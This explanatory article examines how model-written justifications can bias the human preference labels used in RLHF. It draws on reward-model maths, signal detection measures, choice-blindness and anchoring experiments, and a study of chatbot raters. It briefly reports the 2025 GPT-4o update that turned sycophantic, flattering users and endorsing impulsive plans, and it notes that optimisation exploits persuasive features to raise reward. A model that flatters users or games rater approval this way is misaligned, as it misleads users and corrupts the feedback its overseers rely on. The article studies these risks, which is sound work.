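# Human preference data contaminated by the model outputs raters are judging

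## How preference ratings train a model, and how an answer can bias its own rating

Human preference data are records of which AI outputs people judged to be better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay people to compare answers or collect clicks from ordinary users. They then train their models to produce more of what those people favoured. A person who judges outputs is called a rater. Each recorded judgement is called a preference label, and it can be a choice between two outputs or a score for one.

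The outputs usually contain more than a bare answer. A chatbot's reply about a rash names a likely cause and gives reasons for it, a model's solution to an equation includes the working, and sometimes a second model adds a critique. Text that argues for an answer in this way is a justification, and the rater usually reads it before rating the answer. It may help the rater see whether the answer is right. It may also lead the rater to approve of an answer more than it deserves. The label is then contaminated, because the justification has changed the rating in a way that does not reflect the answer's quality.

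### From two answers to a trained model

The standard way to train on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three stages. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and indicate which they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. Google's engineers used this method for *Gemma* (2024), a family of open models, with pairs they collected from human raters.

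Comparisons suit tasks that have no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text), Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Nobody can mark either poem correct, but most people can pick one, which is much easier than writing a better poem. Rating formats vary. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no tie, which forced the rater to lean one way; the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties; many products collect only a thumb up or down. Most developers then reduce the graded judgements to a chosen output and a rejected one.

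To build a reward model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the reward r. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

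Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the gap.

The training procedure infers scores from raters' choices. For each pair, it computes a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. If A scores one point higher than B, each choice of A adds 0.31 to the total and each choice of B adds 1.31. Over many labels, the gap between the two scores settles near the value at which the predicted share of choices for A equals the actual share.

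In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) defines the goal as maximising the expected reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference version. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Raters never see most of these answers, so their judgement affects them only through the reward model's scores.

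The Bradley–Terry formula allows for raters who err. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats it as a description of how a noisy or unreliable rater produces labels from an underlying utility. Random errors in both directions do little harm once there are enough labels, but contamination pushes ratings in one direction. In the pair above, 73% of raters choose A on its merits. If adding a fluent explanation to A raises its share to 82%, the best-fitting gap rises from 1 to 1.5, and the extra half point rewards the explanation's appeal. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the estimate of 1.5 more precise without removing this bias.

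As Lambert points out, a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one number, together with the rater's psychology, the interface, and whatever the framing of the comparison encouraged. These influences can't be separated by looking at the score. Because only differences between scores matter, the effects of two equally persuasive explanations would cancel out. Bias arises when some outputs are more persuasive than others, and the optimisation stage amounts to a search for any difference that raises the score.

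### Where laboratories still use human preferences

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside two alternatives. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model grade the answer on each criterion.

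In Constitutional AI, an approach Anthropic introduced, people write a constitution, a set of principles for the model's behaviour. An AI judge, a language model that takes the place of a human rater, decides which of two outputs fits the principles better, and its verdict becomes the preference label. Training can then proceed as before. According to Wikipedia, the purpose is to make Claude harmless and helpful without extensive or expensive human feedback. Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not by itself remove contamination, because explanations can sway AI judges too.

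Anthropic still uses paid raters alongside its constitution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes post-training aimed at the values in the constitution, and Anthropic gives the same aim for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The card also reports that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists text and image preference data used during reinforcement learning, but does not break down how much came from people and how much from AI judges. Chats may also enter training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons.

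Google is more explicit about its use of human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "human-preference data" in the post-training set and includes reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" among its safety measures, where a critic is a model that grades responses. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) also lists human-preference data for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google sells the method too, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune a Gemini model on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. It recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to capture with specific labels.

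OpenAI's recent disclosures are vaguer. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and data that vendors and experienced professionals create, but it does not name preference data. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", which could include ratings.

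On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that its reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, and that this update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Small-scale tests before launch had looked good because the users who tried the model liked it. User approval was therefore part of both the training signal and the check on the result. Flattery in an answer affects its rating in the same way a justification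 does, though it is not strictly a justification.

A developer can also train on human preferences without hiring raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, collected no new human labels. For open-ended quality, which no program can check, it used an existing open reward model to score everything its model wrote. Any bias in the labels behind such a reward model passes to every model trained against it. How far this happens is hard to judge from outside because, according to Lambert, the collection and processing of preference data is the most opaque part of modern post-training.

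### What a justification can do to a rater

Suppose a rater is judging an answer about whether a tenant can end a lease early. The answer is "yes", followed by three sentences of reasoning that refer to a break clause in the lease.

The reasoning may simply inform her. She may look up the clause and reject the answer because the clause applies only after twelve months, or find that it does apply and accept the answer on better grounds. This does happen, as one participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Participants also followed the AI's advice far more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. That difference alone is weak evidence that the explanations helped, since people can often recognise a right answer without them. Participants reported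 using the explanations only slightly more when the AI was correct (55.5%) than when it was incorrect (48.1%), so their use was not very selective.

A second possibility is that the reasoning shifts her rating toward its own conclusion. She had thought the answer was probably no, but after reading a confident yes, she settles on "probably yes" without checking anything. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of a value or answer seen beforehand.

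On other questions, the rater may have had no view before reading the answer. For example, she may never have thought about whether a reply to a grieving customer should open with an apology or with practical help. People often form a preference while answering a question about it, so the model's argument for the opening it chose may become her opinion.

Many rating tasks also ask for a reason in a comment box, and she writes that the answer was thorough and cited the lease. The justification made those same points, and she sincerely believes they decided her rating, but she had actually gone along with a confident tone. Giving sincere reasons that did not produce the judgement is called confabulation. It particularly harms quality control, because a supervisor who reads her comment sees a well-argued label.

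Developers who train on a rater's label assume that she was informed. Ghafouri and colleagues spell out the premises behind RLHF: each person has a preference about the response, the rating task captures it, and combining raters who disagree recovers the true signal. A justification in the response can break the second premise by pulling the rating away from the rater's own view, or the first by supplying a view when she had none. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the premises to hold reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many tasks in which the responses clearly differ in quality meet those conditions.

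### Measuring contamination

A single label doesn't show how the rater arrived at it, but comparing two groups of raters can show how justifications affect their judgements. Researchers take a set of right and wrong answers and randomly assign raters to see them either with their justifications or alone. They measure contamination by comparing how much the justifications change acceptance of wrong answers with how much they change acceptance of right ones. If raters accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the justifications informed them. If they accept more of both, the justifications persuaded them regardless of whether the answers were right.

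Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, turns this comparison into two numbers. Discriminability is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion is how convincing an answer must be before the judge accepts it. A lenient judge and a strict one can have the same discriminability. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) makes this distinction when it applies the theory to recommender systems that explain their suggestions.

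Both numbers come from the same two rates. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that raters accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. A function z converts each rate into a distance on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two converted rates. The criterion c is their average with the sign reversed, so that a negative c means a readiness to accept:

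d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The invented figures below show how the measures behave. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts when 50% and 80% of the answers are right, respectively.

| Group | H | F | d′ | c | Correct verdicts, 50% of answers right | Correct verdicts, 80% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
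| Justification informs | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.07 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Justification only persuades | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% | 78% |

In the bottom row, the raters are no better at telling right from wrong than the group without justifications, but they accept answers more readily. When most answers are right, this raises their overall accuracy by eight points, even though they accept far more of the wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) warns that accuracy can also hide a decline in AI judges' ability to catch errors.

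The conversion by z matters most near the ends of the scale. Suppose justifications lift acceptance of right answers from 95% to 99%, and of wrong answers from 30% to 56%. On the converted scale both rates have risen by almost the same amount and d′ has barely changed, although in raw percentages the effect seems confined to wrong answers. This reading relies on the usual assumption that the judge's impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out, so the raw rates are worth checking too. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need adjusting because their z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half a case to each count, so that ten acceptances out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

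The same work treats over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A rater who knows that nineteen answers in twenty are right has good reason to accept readily. The control group is needed because both groups judge the same answers for the same stakes, so if the threshold drops only among those who read the justifications, something other than how common errors are must explain it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts a hit when people catch an error, while the definition above counts one when they accept a right answer. Readers who compare studies need to check which definition each uses, because switching between them reverses the sign of c, though it leaves d′ unchanged.

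Researchers can sometimes estimate hit and false alarm rates from data collected for other purposes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when a person who first disagreed with the AI accepts its correct advice, and a false alarm when they accept incorrect advice. Some of the datasets didn't record the person's initial decision, so the researchers compared an advised group with a control group on each case and divided the actual change in disagreement by the largest possible change. If 60% of the control group disagreed with the AI on a case and 45% of the advised group did, the acceptance rate would be 15 out of 60, or a quarter.

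All of this requires a known right answer, because H and F are defined only when answers can be sorted into right and wrong. Arithmetic, working code and checkable facts meet that requirement, but in those areas an automatic check can often replace the rater. Developers turned to preference labels in the first place for questions of taste and value, which have no known right answer. With the goldfish poems, an experimenter could still show one group the model's account of why its poem is good and find that the poem's share of the vote rises by twenty points. That would show that the account changed people's choices, but not whether readers had noticed a good line or been persuaded to like a bad one.

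## The swapped-choice experiments: people defending answers they did not pick

Where no answer key exists, a developer might ask raters to explain their choices. If a rater wrote that she picked one goldfish poem for its last line, the developer could conclude that she wasn't swayed by the model's account of its own poem. That conclusion depends on her knowing why she chose the poem, and psychologists have doubted for half a century that people generally know the reasons for their choices.

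### Reasons that miss the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. According to Wu (2026) in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none named position as a reason. Nearly everyone denied the effect when the researchers asked about it directly, according to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

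Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer the question "why?" from a theory of what usually causes such choices. People mention the quality of the stockings they chose because position on a table doesn't seem like a plausible reason for liking a pair. Such reports happen to be correct when the real cause is noticeable and also sounds like a good reason. This would explain why the rater judging the lease question mentioned thoroughness, since a confident tone is not an accepted reason for preferring an answer.

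Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell, who had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had written freely moved towards the view they had argued for. When they were asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. A rater persuaded by a justification could likewise sincerely report that it had not changed her mind. This weakens any evidence based on asking people how much an explanation influenced them, including the self-reports in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

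The stockings result shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but it can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about her own reasons, since some might have picked the rightmost pair anyway. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, and complained that no experimental programme had carried it on. They offered their own method as the remedy.

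### Faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, borrowed their method from card magic. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a hidden duplicate to swap the photographs, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected.

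The 120 participants went through 354 usable swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Including every suspicion they voiced in an interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Here the term means only that people fail to report that the rejected option has replaced their choice, because the experimenters counted reports.

People who could look at the faces for as long as they liked caught more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but they caught no more than 27% even when the faces were clearly dissimilar. Overall, how alike the two faces were did not affect how many swaps people caught.

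Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for swapped faces with the reasons they gave for faces they had chosen. Three judges who did not know which were which scored the statements for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. Some statements about swapped faces could only refer to the new face. The researchers give the example of a person who chose a blonde woman and then says he liked her dark hair. Other statements could only refer to the original, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn. Some people who did not report the swap therefore still showed traces of their real choice.

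A listener can't use fluency, detail or confidence to tell the reasons people give for real choices from those they give for swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility, without adopting it, that people make up their reasons for real choices too. The match between the two sets of reasons doesn't establish this, because someone explaining a real choice may remember why she made it, while someone explaining a swapped one may be inventing reasons just as fluently.

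### Moral and political opinions

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people keep better track of their moral views than of a mild liking for a stranger's face. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated abstract principles, and half rated statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email. The original statements were on a lightly glued slip. When the participant folded the page back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath, with the ratings unchanged. A person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

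The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, even counting suspicions they mentioned only during the debriefing, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Because the 69% counts people who each had two chances to miss a reversal, it isn't directly comparable to the 87% of individual face swaps that went unreported. By either measure, participants noticed changes to their opinions more often than changes to their choices of faces.

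Judges who read transcripts of what people said next, without knowing the original ratings, agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own stated view at least once. The judges' estimates of each speaker's position correlated at 0.71 with the reversed rating, so participants with more extreme altered answers tended to argue for them more strongly.

People corrected reversals more often when their opinions were stronger, meaning their ratings were further from the middle of the scale. But they still missed 31% of reversals when the original rating was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral convictions in general as strong were no more likely than others to correct a reversal.

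Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, repeated the trick during the 2010 Swedish general election. Participants marked how far they agreed with twelve policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. On average he altered 6.8 answers and asked about four of those, and participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. He then added up the answers on the form. Few participants had corrected enough to undo the manipulation, so 92% ended with a total that put them in the opposing camp, and they all accepted it as their own.

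### Whether the preference follows the defence

If defending an option makes people like it, a rater who talks herself into a view could carry it into her later labels. The evidence for this is mixed.

The Swedish participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line before and after the survey. Those with altered forms moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, compared with 1.7 for 47 people whose answers the experimenter left alone. One in ten switched from a firm intention for one coalition to a firm intention for the other. Hall and colleagues put the share willing to consider a switch at 48%, but this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. The participants with altered forms had just watched someone tally what seemed to be their own opinions, so it was sensible for them to move towards the coalition that apparently shared their views,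 even though the tally was false.

Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that swapped preferences for faces carried over into later choices. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) pointed to a possible flaw in that work. Right after each choice, participants had rated the supposedly chosen face before the other one, and the order alone could have created the difference in scores. Taya and colleagues moved all the ratings into a separate task about six minutes later. Their 32 participants in Singapore reported 16.9% of swaps at the time, close to the original rate. The table gives results for the 25 who also repeated the ratings online about two weeks later. Each number shows, in standard deviations, how much more attractive they found the face they had picked than the one they had rejected.

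| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the rejected face as if chosen | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Defending the rejected face weakened people's preference for their real choice, but on average they still liked that choice better. Two weeks later the effect was gone. Explaining a genuine choice strengthened the preference for it. Asking raters to explain their choices in a comment box may therefore change their opinions as well as record them. However, people who explained a choice in this experiment also saw the face again, and Taya and colleagues could not fully separate the two effects.

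Political attitudes may shift for longer. Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that people who accepted altered answers moved their attitudes in the same direction and kept the change for at least a week. *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) summarises that result and reports a more limited one. Shortly before the 2016 US election, 122 people compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as experience and courage. Most of them were in New York for the first presidential debate or in the city's parks. The experimenters moved many of one group's polarised answers towards the middle. That group corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% of the group gave reasons for their apparent open-mindedness. However, their ratings of each candidate's competence did not differ from those of people whose answers were not altered.

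Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran the Swedish design before Argentina's 2015 presidential election but did not reproduce its most dramatic result, a change in voting intentions. Of 56 people interviewed in the street, none who had named a candidate changed their intention, although they had missed 60% of the altered answers they were asked to justify. Some said their feelings ruled out the other party, and others said the questions had not touched on what they really believed. In an online version, which 3,106 people completed, about 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, as did 3.9% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

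The online participants also rated their confidence in each answer as shown on screen. Their confidence averaged 74.2 out of 100 for altered answers they let stand, and 80.4 for untouched answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, meaning only that participants' behaviour showed no awareness of the change. Some may well have noticed and not bothered to object.

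People notice swapped answers far more often in some areas than in others. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and then altered their written answers about it. Most of those who missed the change later remembered the event in line with the false answer. But the paper also reviews experiments in which witnesses missed 6% or none of the swaps in their choices from a photo line-up, and one in which people missed about 10% of the changes to answers about their own past misconduct. People seem most likely to miss a swap when they know little about the thing they chose and have no stake in it. That probably describes someone paid to compare two unfamiliar chatbot answers to a stranger's question.

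### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu applied the swapped-choice method to ratings of chatbot answers. Wu's paper also covers AI judges and reward models trained on corrupted labels, but its first experiment studied people. Wu recruited 50 raters through Prolific, a site where researchers hire participants, and gave each rater 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations that Anthropic compiled with preference labels for training models to be helpful and harmless.

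A rater read the question, saw two answers side by side and clicked the one they thought was better. On half of the trials, a new page appeared less than a second later, showing a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" with a prompt to give a reason. For four of each rater's pairs, that page showed the answer the rater had rejected. The answer had no A or B label, and the rater could not go back to compare the two.

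Raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps and did not report the other 182 (91%). All 18 reports came from 11 people, who did not report the other 26 of their 44 swaps. Another nine raters reported nothing during the task but described the substitution in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40% of the sample showed some awareness of it. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the unreported share. This interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each of the 50 raters had four, so the true uncertainty is greater.

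Wu then classified what the raters had written on the swapped trials according to which answer it described.

| Category | What the comment contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | An explicit statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Recalled | Details found in the answer the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Accepted | Details found in the rejected answer now on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
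| Generic | Praise that would fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In Wu's example of an accepted swap, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The rater chose a hesitant answer, which explained that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, that people came to associate the planet with the Devil, and that the name may have passed to Lucifer as a result. The rejected answer confused Lucifer with Venus, calling Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, and never addressed the "why". When the page presented this rejected answer as the rater's choice, the rater praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

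Only the rejected answer ranks the object by brightness, so the comment can't be a memory of why the rater chose the other one. The comment also calls the rejected answer accurate, though that answer contains an obvious mistake. Anyone who later opened the record would find a label for the answer about Venus next to a reason for preferring the rejected answer. A reader who didn't have the rejected answer's text would take the comment for a good explanation of the label.

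This example is the clearest kind of confabulation, which Wu found in about a fifth of the swaps. In the considerably larger recalled category, the comments described the answer the rater had actually picked. One rater praised details about Columbus's aims that appeared only in the original choice. Some of these raters may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Others may have written from memory without reading the new page closely, in which case they gave an honest reason for a real choice. The generic comments ("Good response. I like it") are not evidence for either possibility.

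### What the 91% measures

The software stored each rater's click before swapping the answers, so the 182 unreported swaps did not change any labels. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work, so the experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels, or any other share, are wrong. Wu also did not measure contamination, because the experiment did not vary how persuasively an answer argued for itself.

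Wu concludes more broadly that raters form their preferences while answering, and that whatever shaped those preferences at that moment carries over into the training data. The swap results fit this account, because a person with a firm view should be more likely to object when someone attributes the opposite view to her. The results would also fit if raters had a slight preference, recorded it correctly and then lost interest. Wu's raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Evidently many of the pairs were close calls or many of the raters were not trying very hard, and in either case they would have had little reason to defend their choice. Researchers have to ask the same person about the same pair again to find out whether the labels themselves are unstable.

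The experiment is more informative about written reasons. Developers may collect these to check raters' work or to teach a model what makes one answer better than another. Wu's raters wrote comments that fitted answers they had turned down, and these were no different in length or timing from their comments on real choices. A comment that fits the chosen answer is therefore weak evidence that the feature it mentions led the rater to choose that answer, though developers will naturally trust such a comment. A swap can't show how often raters invent reasons when nobody has deceived them.

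Several features of the design could have raised or lowered the 91%. The page stated the false choice as a fact, and people generally assume that a website has recorded their clicks correctly. Professional rating tools often keep both answers in view, which would make a substitution much easier to spot. Most rating work does not ask for a written reason, and being asked for one might have made raters look harder, or it might have pushed them to write something regardless of what they thought. The 50 participants, all from one website, may not resemble trained raters who do the job for months.

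The results also depend on how the comments were coded. Language models classified them, and Wu reports a manual check but no independent set of human codes. The two models that judged whether a comment says "this is not the answer I selected" agreed every time, but that is an easy decision, and matching a comment to one of the two answers takes more judgement. When three further models reviewed the accepted category, Wu changed 13 classifications, which is a lot relative to the final count of 42. The rule for detection was also strict, so a rater who only criticised the answer on the screen, which they had supposedly just chosen, counted as having missed the swap.

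### Whether people notice and keep quiet

These counts all depend on participants speaking up. A participant who sees the wrong face may suspect that she pointed at the wrong card, or may not want to accuse a researcher of cheating. Johansson told BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were afraid to say something. In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues gave participants several chances to voice suspicions during the debriefing and thought their surprise was genuine. Both arguments rely on how people behaved after the experimenter had started asking questions.

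In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for direct signs that people notice a swap without saying so. Sixty-four people chose between pictures on a computer, 41 of them between colour photographs and 23 between black-and-white faces. Each person made 30 choices, and after eight of them the computer showed the picture the person had not chosen. It displayed that picture for five seconds before asking for the reason for the choice, while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

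In both groups, participants reported more than half of the swaps as they happened. Their pupils widened about as much on the swaps they did not report as on those they did. Participants who had chosen between colour photographs later picked out 83% of their unreported swaps, compared with only 29% for those who had chosen between faces. Pooling the two groups, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report.

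Ten people in the photograph group never objected during the task, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One exclaimed at the first two swaps that this was not the chosen picture, then gave reasons for choosing it. Others who spoke up only some of the time often blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key. In both groups, people were more likely to report a swap when they had felt confident in their choice.

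The evidence that people silently notice swaps is strong for colour photographs but much weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. Participants in the face group wrongly marked about 9% of the unswapped pairs as swapped, so some of their correct marks were probably lucky guesses. Their pupils widened even on swaps that they neither reported nor recognised later. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence of detection, but it could equally be a reaction that never reached awareness. Participants also marked the sheet after learning about the trick, when a person who remembered both pictures could work out which one she must have chosen without having noticed the swap at the time.

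Grassi and colleagues also counted a clear reference to the original picture as a report, whereas Wu required an explicit complaint. If every recalled comment in Wu's data had counted as a report, raters would have caught 87 of the 200 swaps, and the unreported share would have fallen from 91% to 56.5%. The stricter rule could explain at most that difference, because a rater's comment can match the original answer even if the rater didn't notice the swap.

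Wu cites the pupil study and replies that the distinction makes no difference to training. Rating platforms store labels, not pupil measurements, so a rater who notices and says nothing leaves the same record as one who notices nothing. Wu is right when a fault changes a label after the click and the only safeguard is that the rater might object. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months. When the maintainers corrected the scores, the preferred answer changed in nearly half of the examples.

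The reply is less convincing for ordinary labels, because identical records can differ in how reliably they reflect a preference. A rater who notices a swap but says nothing knows which answer she preferred, which is some reason to trust the label she gave, but one who adopts the rejected answer as her own may have had no settled preference to record. The two would also need different remedies, since a button marked "this is not what I chose" would help only the rater who noticed the swap.

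Wu's reply is strongest when applied to written reasons. Of the ten people in the photograph group who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture the computer showed them, even though they knew it was not their choice. They were not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe the reasons they give. A developer who collected these eight people's comments would still have been misled.

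## The suggested-label experiment: raters adopting what the model proposes

In the swapped-choice experiments, the deception began after people had chosen. Software can also influence raters before they choose, by showing them what a model would answer. Some researchers and developers do this to save labour, having a language model propose a label that a person then approves or corrects. This may cause anchoring, the pull of an answer seen beforehand, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

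### Anchors, prices and unpleasant noises

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people given a 10 and 45 among people given a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

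People can also supply their own anchors. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from the result, but not nearly enough.

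Preferences can move in the same way. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with the highest fifth of numbers would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those with the lowest fifth would pay $16.

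Suggested prices influenced people even when they knew exactly what they were pricing. In a second experiment, 132 participants listened to a piercing tone for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When participants later named the lowest payment they would accept for more of the noise, the 10-cent group averaged 40 cents and the 50-cent group averaged 60. Ariely and colleagues infer that people had no settled price in mind and worked one out when asked. Decision researchers call a preference formed this way a constructed preference, and Wu's account of raters is based on the same idea.

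Later research has supported anchoring in general better than it has supported these famous demonstrations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 80% of people who see a high anchor will give an answer above the average of those who see a low one. The effect stayed large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results, but it was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or one that people merely happened to see. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who tried to repeat the work on prices and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* compares the raw estimates from a large replication project with the original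 ones and finds a real but smaller effect every time.

A model's suggestion is relevant to the question and often correct, so experiments that used a wheel of fortune or social security numbers as anchors are poor guides to how strongly it will influence raters. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors had less influence when they were less informative about the answer. This gives some reason to expect a competent model's suggestion to influence raters more than a number from a wheel of fortune would.

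### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. If so, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In one of the studies, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was far too high or far too low. The high figures raised their estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometres, but a two-minute limit on the task did not significantly increase the effect. The test was imperfect because the limit made people answer faster without making them feel more rushed.

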